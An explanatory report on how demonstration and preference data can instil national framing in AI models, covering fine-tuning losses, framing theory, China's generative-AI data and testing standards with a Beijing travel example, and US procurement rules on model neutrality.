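# National framing in the factual examples that train AI models

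## How a true answer can carry a country's point of view

National framing is selection, naming, emphasis or omission that presents a matter from one country's standpoint without saying so. It is common in school textbooks, encyclopaedias and news reports. Chat assistants can learn it too, because developers train them partly on demonstration data, meaning prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. A fact-checker may find every sentence of such an answer true. The answer can still use the names one government prefers, describe events from that government's point of view and leave out what people across the border would mention first.

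### How developers turn a text predictor into an assistant

An assistant begins as a base model, which learns in pretraining to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

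Those later stages make up post-training. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from demonstrations what an answer looks like. Then they use preference data, which consists of two or more answers to the same prompt, ranked by people or other models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a newer method, in which the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code. No such program can check whether an account of a border dispute is fair to both sides, so within post-training, demonstrations and preference data affect national framing most directly.

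In the classic recipe for using preferences, developers first fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single score *r*. The difference between two scores yields the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen answer and *y_r* the rejected one. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability. When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. When the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is about 0.88 and the loss about 0.13, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that score highly.

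Rankings don't include the judges' reasons, so any feature more common in winning answers than in losing ones can earn a higher score, whether or not the judges cared about it. Length is a familiar example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts using human comparisons. They found that differences in length explained about a third of their larger model's advantage over one trained by imitation alone.

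### What the fine-tuning loss rewards

Fine-tuning on demonstrations works one token at a time. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give the standard loss, which for a single demonstration is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The prompt is *x*, the answer's tokens are *y₁* to *y_T*, and π is the probability that the model, with its current settings θ, assigns to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompt serves as context but adds nothing to the loss, because the sum covers only the answer. The model therefore learns to reproduce the wording of whoever wrote the answer, not of whoever asked the question.

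Suppose a demonstration contains the sentence "In 1982 Britain and Argentina fought over the Malvinas", and that before training the model gives "Falklands" a probability of 0.6 at the last position, "Malvinas" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Treat each name as one token. The loss at that position is −log 0.3, or about 1.2. Xie and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to a token's raw score is the model's probability for that token minus its target probability, which is 1 for the token in the demonstration and 0 for all others. The slope is therefore −0.7 for "Malvinas" and +0.6 for "Falklands". Training moves against the slope, so it makes "Malvinas" more likely and "Falklands" less likely.

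The loss and the correction are the same when a demonstration wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and the model had put 0.6 on "Canberra" and 0.3 on "Sydney". The formula doesn't distinguish a false statement from a choice between two names for one place. Stiennon and colleagues criticized imitation training in 2020 because its objective treats made-up facts and the choice among synonyms alike. They considered the choice among synonyms unimportant, which is fair for a summary of a Reddit post, but the choice of name for a disputed territory can be the main issue.

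Omissions also affect the loss, though less obviously. Suppose the full answer is: "In 1903 Panama granted the United States control of the Canal Zone by treaty." This omits that, two weeks earlier, American warships had helped to keep Colombia from putting down Panama's secession. The answer ends with a stop marker, and at that position the target is 1 for stopping and 0 for every token that would continue the answer. So although the missing sentence has no terms of its own in the loss, if the model had been likely to go on to mention the secession, training makes that less likely.

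Some newer variants of fine-tuning weaken this effect. One family multiplies each token's term by the probability the model already gives that token, which would cut the push towards "Malvinas" from 0.7 to 0.21. The model's wording then depends more on pretraining and less on the demonstration, so the method may replace one source of framing with another. Xie and colleagues tested their own variant on reasoning tasks, which don't show whether this happens.

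Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. LIMA, an influential paper, argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later tuning mainly teaches format. Lambert thinks this badly understates the effect of post-training, though he agrees that a few thousand demonstrations can change a model substantially. Fine-tuning can introduce national framing on either view, since much of that framing is style.

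### What framing means

Media scholars studied this problem long before chat assistants existed. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning that an audience will more readily notice, understand or remember them. The selection promotes a particular way of defining a problem, explaining its cause, judging it or dealing with it. His example is American foreign news during the cold war, which presented certain civil wars as problems caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels morally and recommended American support for the other side.

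Framing does not require a false statement. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

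The definition of framing includes omission, since Entman holds that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes. He adds that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still pass on a dominant frame. He also warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on readers, who bring their own ideas to it. Training a model differs from reading because the loss covers every token, including those a reader would skip. Even so, a model that reproduces a phrase in one answer may not apply the same outlook to a new question, and only experiments can show whether it does.

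Critics of framing research object that researchers use "framing" so loosely that it explains little. A checker can guard against this by pointing to a specific detail, such as a name, a verb or a missing fact, and showing how another country's account would differ on that point.

### Where to look for it

Place names are the easiest to spot. It is correct that the islands lie some 480 kilometres off Patagonia, whether the writer calls them the Malvinas or the Falkland Islands. Some names mislead without taking sides. In Korea, "East Sea" means what Japan calls the Sea of Japan, and in Vietnam it means the South China Sea. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, adds that once a term has become standard, a speaker who uses another may lose credibility or not be understood. A writer of demonstrations may well use the name common in their own country without noticing that there is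 another.

The choice of facts can also carry a country's point of view. Asked what British rule did in India, one writer lists the railways, the courts and the civil service. Another lists the Bengal famine of 1943, trade rules that favoured Lancashire cloth, and the shootings at Amritsar. Every item on both lists is true. Omission is the related case in which leaving out one fact changes the meaning of the rest, as leaving out the secession does in the Panama answer. It is the hardest carrier to find, because the answer contains no sign of what is missing. The checker has to compare the answer with a second account, preferably one from the other country concerned.

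Evaluative adjectives show a country's point of view openly. A Turkish writer may praise the "heroic defence" of Gallipoli in 1915, and an Australian the "gallant landing" on the same shore. The point of view is harder to notice in verbs. A writer can report that "Police shot eleven protesters dead" or, just as truly, that "Eleven protesters died in clashes", which leaves out who killed them. Different writers may say that the same army "entered", "invaded" or "liberated" a town.

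A sentence such as "The reform lifted four million people out of poverty" may repeat a ministry's press release, and it may even be correct by the ministry's own poverty line. But it omits the attribution. A reader who sees "The ministry counts four million people" can ask how the ministry counted.

The last way a true answer can carry a country's point of view is by assuming a home country without naming it. "The president can serve two terms" is a good answer in the United States, but it doesn't say which country it means. "Before the war" and "overseas" also assume a home country. People write this way when they expect their readers to live in the same country. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that the people who supplied examples for an early and influential round of instruction tuning were not representative and that the data was almost entirely in English.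 Reviewers in a group like that might all accept "the president" without asking which country is meant.

### Errors, refusals and party bias

National framing can pass a check against sources that would catch a factual error. The two sometimes overlap, since an official claim stated without attribution may also be false. Refusal is a separate category, because a model that declines to discuss a border gives no account of it, and an auditor can count refusals without judging any wording. But a four-paragraph answer that avoids the disputed part should be recorded as an omission, not a refusal.

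Domestic party bias, a lean towards one side of a country's internal politics, is easy to mistake for national framing, but a test for one can miss the other entirely. Entman describes how American news coverage before the Gulf War of 1991 included a real contest between going to war at once and trying sanctions first, with war likely later. The coverage hardly presented negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option, because political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for it. An answer that gave the two American camps equal space would do well on a test of party balance but still keep the frame they shared.

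### A travel answer about Beijing

One example comes from China's standard on data annotation, the work of writing and labelling training examples. The authorities published a draft for comment in April 2024, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University later translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). In one of the sample prompts in Appendix A, a user who is about to travel to Beijing asks to hear about the city. The draft treats the answer as ordinary, useful work, listing it under functional annotation, which covers examples that teach a model to do tasks. Safety annotation, which teaches a model to avoid listed risks, including political ones, has its own samples, such as a question about running a red light.

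The table goes through the answer in order and leaves out only the closing wish for a pleasant trip.

| Part of the answer | Fact | Praise of the city | Praise of nation or civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and role | Capital, on the edge of the North China Plain; political, economic, cultural and transport centre | None | None |
| History | A long history | "ancient yet modern", "rich cultural heritage" | Among "the most important symbols of the Chinese nation" |
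| Landmarks | Tiananmen Square, the Forbidden City, the Summer Palace, the Great Wall at Badaling | None | They "bear witness to thousands of years of Chinese history" |
| Business district | It exists | "prosperity and vitality" | None |
| Scenery | Lakes and hills at the Summer Palace, gardens at the Old Summer Palace | "breathtaking", "picturesque", "elegant" | None |
| Arts | Peking opera and *jingyun dagu*, a form of sung storytelling | "unique charm", "vibrant and captivating" | "the excellence of Chinese traditional culture" |
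| Conclusion | Political heart of China | "steeped in history", "a perfect destination" | A place to "explore Chinese civilization and experience the charm of China" |

Most of the praise resembles what a tourist brochure for Paris or Istanbul would contain. The four phrases in the last column, however, praise the nation when the question was about a city, and a traveller doesn't need them to plan the trip. One is also questionable, since none of the four landmarks, as they stand today, is much more than six hundred years old. In CSET's English version, the four phrases take up about 41 of the answer's 246 words, or a sixth. Standard fine-tuning gives each token the same weight, so very roughly a sixth of the training signal from this example trains the model to add praise of the nation to travel advice.

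The omissions are harder to judge. The answer includes Tiananmen Square without mentioning the killings of 1989, which many foreign visitors would think of first, though plenty of short travel guides leave them out too. It includes the Old Summer Palace for its elegant gardens but doesn't mention that British and French troops looted it in 1860 and the British then burned it. A writer intent on national grievance would almost certainly have mentioned that. The answer reads more like promotional prose written out of habit than like a political brief, but that habit is enough to put a national frame into training data.

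The appendix then uses the same prompt as a sample of preference data, with the long answer as the positive example. The negative example in the draft is two sentences describing Beijing as the capital and one of the country's most important cities, and as vibrant, charming and worth a visit. It praises the city but not Chinese civilisation.

The draft gives no reason for this ranking. The short reply probably ranks lower because it names nothing to see, and the draft lists usefulness among the qualities of a good response. The finished standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), supports that reading. It was issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and one other body, and took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the long answer, including the praise, but has a new negative example that advises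 the user to skip Beijing and go to Nanjing. A note explains that this reply fails the clause on usefulness.

Even if the answers were ranked by usefulness, training may still reward praise. The long answer in the draft is about ten times the length of the short one, names specific sights and celebrates the nation, but the reward model is trained only on the fact that it won. Over thousands of comparisons, praise would raise an answer's score if detailed answers were usually also patriotic, but not if plain detailed answers won as often.

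All this is inferred from a single sample. The appendix is informative, which in a standard means that it gives examples but sets no requirements, and the version with the two-sentence reply was only a draft. Neither version includes a third answer with all the sights and none of the four phrases, so the sample doesn't show whether annotators prefer the detail or the praise.

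## What China's rules ask of training examples

The sample answer about Beijing comes from one of three national standards that took effect in China on 1 November 2025. The standards fill in the details of a 2023 regulation that applies to any company offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China. Together, the four documents cover choosing training text, writing examples, testing the model and filing the service with the internet regulator. They can influence which account of an event a model learns, even though none of them contains an approved account, because they make some true statements risky to include and limit how often the model may decline to answer.

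### The 2023 regulation

Seven Chinese central government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which have applied since 15 August 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company or university that builds a model without offering it to that public, so the first thing to check about a Chinese model is whether its developer runs a public service on the mainland.

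Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of twelve terms, including patriotism, that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. It also bans certain content. Some of the bans, such as the one on promoting terrorism, would be familiar in many countries. Others protect the standing of the state, including bans on undermining national unity and on harming "the nation's image". The article also requires providers to prevent discrimination, including by nationality, when they select training data. It therefore prohibits answers that belittle foreigners but not answers that merely praise China.

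Article 7 requires providers to take effective measures to increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. Article 8 requires them to write clear rules for data annotators, train them and check samples of their work. Articles 4 and 7 can conflict, since a true and objective sentence may harm a country's image. The Measures contain no rule for deciding which article prevails.

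Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content in its model's output must stop generating it, report it to the authorities and correct the fault by means such as further training. A single illegal answer can therefore lead to a new set of training examples.

Article 6 promotes public platforms for training data and calls for more high-quality public data. Such platforms could supply developers with text that officials have already accepted, which would leave them with less filtering to do and a lower risk of a violation. But the article doesn't name a corpus or require anyone to use one.

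### Choosing and filtering the text

Developers can find specific figures in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654. The GB/T prefix means it is a recommended national standard. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

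Its Appendix A lists 31 risks in training data and generated content:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harming the "national image", obscenity, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
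| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, useless answers |

The standard lists harm to the national image in the same entry as threats to national security and the national interest. The entry makes no exception for true statements, and false information has a separate entry. On the wording alone, a sentence that makes China look bad can fall under the entry even if it is accurate. CSET, which also translated this standard, reads the political risks in the same way. In its note on the draft annotation standard, it explains that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

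The developer applies the list of risks several times. Before collecting from a website, data supplier or open dataset, it samples the source and rejects it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content showing any of the first 29 risks. It samples again after collection, with the same limit. It then filters all the remaining text, and may use keywords, a classification model or human reviewers to do so. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values, and the developer updates it every week.

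The last check covers the data that remains after the earlier steps. Assessors review at least 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images, and 96 percent must be free of the listed risks, so a sample of 4,000 could pass with 160 bad items. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that must be free of the same risks.

SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) allows a small amount of listed risk content in pretraining text but requires filtering to remove all known risk content from fine-tuning data. A critical account of an event may therefore remain in the pretraining text while the demonstrations used for fine-tuning omit it. The model could then acquire information about the event without learning to mention it.

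GB/T 45652 also requires developers who take training material from another AI service to record the provider, the version and the date. Many developers generate demonstrations this way, and a checker could use the record to see whether the answers came from a Chinese or a foreign model. The standard includes a further, optional check for data that conflict with "human values" or ethics, but it does not define those values.

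Both standards regulate the national origin of text. A developer that uses foreign data must combine it with a reasonable share of domestic data in the same training batch, and GB/T 45652 extends this to fine-tuning. Neither standard gives a figure for a reasonable share. The Chinese word translated here as "foreign", *jingwai*, means outside the mainland's borders, so it includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

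The requirement works in only one direction, since a dataset with no foreign text passes under the assessment method in GB/T 45654. The diversity rule doesn't change this, because it concerns only the number of sources. GB/T 45652 sets a minimum of two sources for each type of data, such as text in one language, with each source supplying at least 1 percent, so two mainland newspapers that print the same agency reports would meet it.

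### Writing the examples

The Beijing answer appears in the third standard, GB/T 45674, which governs annotators' work. The standard keeps the draft's division between functional and safety annotation. Annotators need training in the rules and the law, and they must pass an examination before they start. A different person reviews their work.

Functional examples must be truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Reviewers check factual statements, such as those about geography, history and science. They also treat an unusual or personal style as a defect unless the task calls for one. Functional examples may not contain risk content either, so the political list also applies to them. The developer inspects a sample of every batch by hand. If it finds inaccurate content, annotators must redo the work, but if it finds illegal or unhealthy content, it must discard the batch.

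These penalties give annotators a reason to leave facts out. An example with a wrong date has to be redone, while a true sentence that a reviewer considers harmful to the national image could get the whole batch thrown out. Leaving out a fact breaks neither rule, and a reviewer would object only if the omission made the answer unhelpful. An annotator who is unsure about a sentence is therefore usually better off deleting it than defending it. The standard doesn't require such omissions, and how common they are depends on how strictly each company's reviewers interpret the list.

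When annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes the final ruling and accepts the result, sends it back or discards it. This is a sensible way to settle a question of grammar, but for a disputed border it may reduce two defensible accounts to one demonstration, unless the company's own rules tell annotators to include both.

The 2024 draft of the standard recommended that safety examples make up at least 30 percent of the annotation used for fine-tuning. The final version lowered the recommended minimum to 3 percent and applied it to all annotated data. Assessors look up the figure, but it doesn't affect whether a developer passes.

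No document explains the cut, but cost is a plausible reason. The draft lists three drafting organisations, all public bodies. The final version adds dozens more, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and other companies that would have had to pay for the extra examples.

The drop is smaller than it looks, because the final text also recommends at least 200 safety examples for each of the 31 risks. If each example covers only one risk, that makes 6,200 examples, or about 12 percent of a set of 50,000. The draft's rule would have required 15,000 in a set that size. The final text's 3 percent figure comes to more than 6,200 only when a set has more than about 207,000 examples.

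Functional annotation can make up most of a compliant dataset, and as much as 97 percent of a very large one. A checker who looks for political influence only in the safety examples would miss most of the data, including every answer about travel, history or culture that an annotator wrote as ordinary help.

### Testing the model with two question banks

After training, the developer tests the model's answers, and GB/T 45654 requires that at least 90 percent of them contain none of the 31 risks. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draws at least 1,000 for the test, so a model tested on 1,000 could pass with 100 risky answers. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing. Read literally, this means that a filter between the model and the user can't help the model reach 90 percent. The standard suggests fine-tuning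 on safety annotation as one way to make the model itself produce acceptable text.

A model could do very well on that test by refusing everything sensitive, but a separate rule says it must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy content, and must answer all others. Two more question banks test whether the model follows this rule.

| | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
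|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 500 | 500 |
| Subjects | The 17 risks concerning socialist values and discrimination | China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs; also gender, age, occupation and health |
| Minimum per subject | 20 | 20 |
| Questions drawn for the test | At least 300 | At least 300 |
| Pass mark | At least 95 percent refused | At most 5 percent refused |

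"Heroic martyrs" are people the state honours for dying for the country. In a test of 300 questions about such subjects, a model may refuse no more than 15.

Questions about China's image therefore appear in both question banks. A request for a speech insulting the country belongs in the bank of questions to refuse, while an ordinary question about its reputation abroad belongs in the bank of questions to answer. Developers are expected to update both banks at least once a month, so the division between them can change. The rules are more flexible for specialised models. The developer of a medical chatbot, for example, may leave history out of the questions it has to answer, but must then include history among the questions it refuses.

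### Why developers may teach an approved answer

Together, the ban on listed content and the duty to answer leave a developer with few options. Suppose a user asks what the Great Leap Forward was. Mao Zedong launched this campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming in 1958, and the famine that followed killed tens of millions of people by most historians' estimates. The question concerns China's history and isn't extreme, so on a plain reading of the rules a general chatbot has to answer it.

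The Communist Party's official wording comes from its 1981 resolution on its own history. The resolution attributes the "serious difficulties" of 1959 to 1961 mainly to errors in the Great Leap Forward and in a political drive against its critics, together with natural disasters and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts. The passage acknowledges serious losses to the country and the people but does not mention famine or deaths. The table shows how four possible answers would probably fare under the rules.

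| Answer | Limit on refusals | Listed risks | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss the subject | Counts towards the 5 percent | Passes | Nothing to check |
| Describes the famine, the death toll and the leaders' responsibility | Passes | May fail as harm to the national image | Passes |
| Repeats the 1981 wording as fact | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Attributes the 1981 wording to the Party and adds historians' estimates | Passes | Depends on the reviewer | Passes |

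The safest choice for a developer is to train the model to repeat the official wording, using demonstrations or preference data that rank it above the alternatives. No rule requires this, and the claim that it is safest is inferred from how the requirements fit together. If that inference is right, counting refusals will miss much of the political influence on a model, because that influence will be in the answers it gives.

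One clause in GB/T 45674 supports the inference directly. When a prompt involves a listed risk, the company's rules must enable annotators to write a response that avoids the risk and is "positively guiding" (*zhengxiang yindaoxing*). So even safety annotation is meant to produce more than refusals. The standard illustrates this with two samples. In one, a user asks how to download pirated software, and the model declines, explains that piracy is illegal and recommends licensed or free programs. In the other, a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine, and the model explains why one is physically impossible. Neither sample is political, but the same technique applied to a political prompt would replace the user's premise with a preferred account.

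The requirement for objectivity counts against the inference. If regulators enforced it strictly, developers should prefer the fourth answer in the table, because it identifies whose account it gives. But the standards give developers little reason to expect strict enforcement. GB/T 45674 explains what it means for a response to be accurate, useful, timely, logical and readable, but not what it means to be objective. Assessors are supposed to check for objectivity without any method or threshold. Under GB/T 45654, they check whether the company's annotation rules include a description of objectivity, so a company can pass without applying that description in practice.

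Under GB/T 45654, developers should also bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". The standard doesn't specify whose perception counts as mainstream. For a service aimed at the mainland public, an official account that schools and newspapers repeat would be an obvious candidate, and a developer could present agreement with it as a sign of accuracy. The drafters chose the Beijing answer as a model example, which suggests that their idea of objectivity allows some national pride.

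Developers have other ways to avoid difficult questions. They write the question banks themselves and could put a question about the Great Leap Forward among those to refuse, even if that stretches the meaning of "obviously extreme". They could also fill the history section with questions about the Tang dynasty. Twenty questions on each of the nine subjects specific to China come to only 180 of the 500, and the other 320 could be easy. The standard also doesn't define a refusal, so a vague reply that changes the subject might count as an answer.

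The inference is therefore most convincing for subjects that are sensitive but widely taught, such as the Korean War or the history of Tibet, because a chatbot can hardly avoid them and an official account is easy to find. The inference is weaker for the few subjects that Chinese media avoid altogether, where a developer may prefer to risk a refusal. Comparing models' answers on both kinds of subject could test it.

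### Filing and enforcement

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Recommended standards acquire force at this stage. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the process using the May 2024 draft of GB/T 45654. Developers submit their annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions with the application. They may hire an outside agency to run the tests, but people in the industry say almost all developers run them themselves.

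The authorities then get access to the model and run their own tests, which may differ from those in the standard. Meeting the standard is therefore necessary for approval but not sufficient, according to Bit Wise. Provincial offices of the CAC often want higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to show that the model refuses at least 97 percent, instead of 95 percent, of the questions it should refuse. Because developers don't know what the authorities will test, they have good reason to train their models to exceed the standard, and the easiest way to do that is to keep answers close to official wording.

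The 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent requirement for answers are in the main text of GB/T 45654. The sampling pass marks of 96 and 98 percent, the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates carry less formal weight because they come from an appendix marked "for reference". A bank of 450 questions, for example, would depart from recommended practice but would not break the law.

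CSET considers it unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies may train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators, and several Chinese lawyers who find the rules on tracing data and protecting copyright hard to enforce. These doubts apply more to the training data than to the models' answers. Officials cannot easily find out what data a model was trained on, but they can quickly test how it answers questions. Companies are therefore likely to face more pressure over answers than over data, and post-training is the cheapest stage at which to respond.

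In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked for something close to this division of labour, with looser controls on training data, outside a few areas such as national security, and more restrictions on output. The treatment of foreign models suggests a similar approach. A February 2024 technical document, on which the standard builds, said that services based on someone else's foundation model should use one already filed with the regulator. Some lawyers thought that a developer could still win approval for an unfiled foreign model, such as Meta's Llama 3, after enough fine-tuning. The drafters of the May 2024 version dropped the clause. An unfiled foreign model would depend almost entirely on the examples added in China to meet the country's content rules.

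Officials can inspect a service after launch, and Article 19 of the Interim Measures then requires the provider to explain where its training data came from and what rules its annotators followed. If other laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

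The number of services under this system has grown quickly. The regulatory news service MLex, in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), reported 748 national filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. The total had reached 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a lighter local registration because they call a model that somebody else has filed. The answers one developer trains its model to give can therefore appear in many products under other names.

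The 2026 filings also include new kinds of service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi, 2026), a guide to China's AI rules from the law firm Han Kun, lists measures on human-like interactive services as that year's addition to the system. The CAC recorded one such service among the 133 filings of September and October, along with three that run on mobile phones. The CAC also requires every application already online to display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. An auditor comparing several Chinese chatbots should check these model names and numbers first, since two products built on the same filed model don't provide independent evidence of how Chinese developers train their models.

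## What other countries' rules ask, and where they conflict

China's standards regulate how companies write and check demonstrations. The United States, the European Union, India and Russia have less specific rules that can still affect what a developer puts in a dataset. The American rules work through government contracts. The European ones require disclosure and, for certain uses, data suited to the place where people will use the system. The Indian and Russian rules are general laws on what people may publish about borders and history.

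### Government purchasing in the United States

The main American text is the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. It binds developers only through their contracts with agencies, so a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it.

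The first principle, truth-seeking, applies when a user wants facts or analysis. The model must be truthful, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

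The drafters evidently had American politics in mind. Their examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, and a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. An answer could treat Republicans and Democrats equally and still describe a foreign war from the US government's point of view. The word "intentionally" also excludes annotators who repeat their own country's usual wording out of habit.

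The order's truth-seeking requirement may apply more broadly. If two governments give contradictory accounts of a border, an answer that presents one account as settled arguably fails to acknowledge uncertainty. But a vendor could reply that every sentence in its answer is true, and the order does not define "objectivity" or "historical accuracy" precisely enough to settle the argument.

The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's ideological judgments through its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), specifications or evaluations. This suits the problem of national framing fairly well, because readers can allow for a standpoint much more easily when the developer declares it.

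The Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to tell agencies how to carry out the order. The memorandum repeats both principles without the reference to DEI. Agencies must write them into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. National security systems are exempt. The memorandum remains in force until 11 December 2027, unless the office decides otherwise. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in a letter that May.

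The memorandum requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, user guides, a channel for complaints about outputs, and a summary document known as a model, system or data card. Agencies may also ask about pretraining and post-training work that affects factual accuracy, tests for political bias, and any fine-tuning by a reseller. These optional questions are the memorandum's most direct way for agencies to learn about demonstration data, though the answers would describe the work and might not include the examples themselves.

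Two of the optional questions concern other countries. An agency may ask what training took place abroad and where, and whether anyone modified the model to comply with another government's regulations. A Chinese developer that had fine-tuned its model to pass the national tests would have to answer yes to the second question, and so would an American developer that had changed its model to comply with European Union regulations. The list has no equivalent question about changes made to satisfy the American government.

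The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on the same day as the order, has a similar imbalance. It recommends that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and CAISI has since tested models from DeepSeek. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, contains no equivalent recommendation to test American models for Washington's talking points. The plan calls for government suppliers to be free of "top-down ideological bias", but it also calls for leading open models "founded on American values", which it doesn't define beyond an emphasis on free speech. The plan only recommends policies, so it doesn't bind developers.

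### How the American contract wording changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the US federal government, drafted a standard AI clause over several months of 2026. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have restricted contractors to systems "developed and produced in the United States". After industry objected, GSA replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for models run from the United States, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

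That second version, open for comment from June to August, came closest to regulating demonstrations. It prohibited contractors from intentionally embedding partisan or ideological judgments "through methods such as training data selection, fine-tuning" and system prompts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that "neutral, nonpartisan" had no testable meaning. It also pointed out that a reseller could follow every configuration instruction and still have to pay for removing the system if the underlying model favored one side.

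The coalition represents companies that would benefit from weaker duties, but its first objection is sound. A tester can measure slant only against a stated reference, and the draft didn't provide one. The coalition asked GSA to supply objective criteria or adopt an established evaluation framework.

GSA instead removed most of the disputed language. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty. "Train" is broad enough to include demonstrations, but the clause sets no standard for them.

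| Text | Wording on neutrality | Connection to training | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order, July 2025 | No "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Models must be "developed in accordance with" the principles | In force for agencies |
| Vought memorandum, December 2025 | No "ideological dogmas" | Optional questions about post-training | In force |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | No dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | System must be "developed and monitored" under the principles | Replaced |
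| GSA draft, June 2026 | No "ideological dogmas" | Names data selection and fine-tuning | Replaced |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | Ban on ideological judgments dropped | Reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" | In effect since 19 October |

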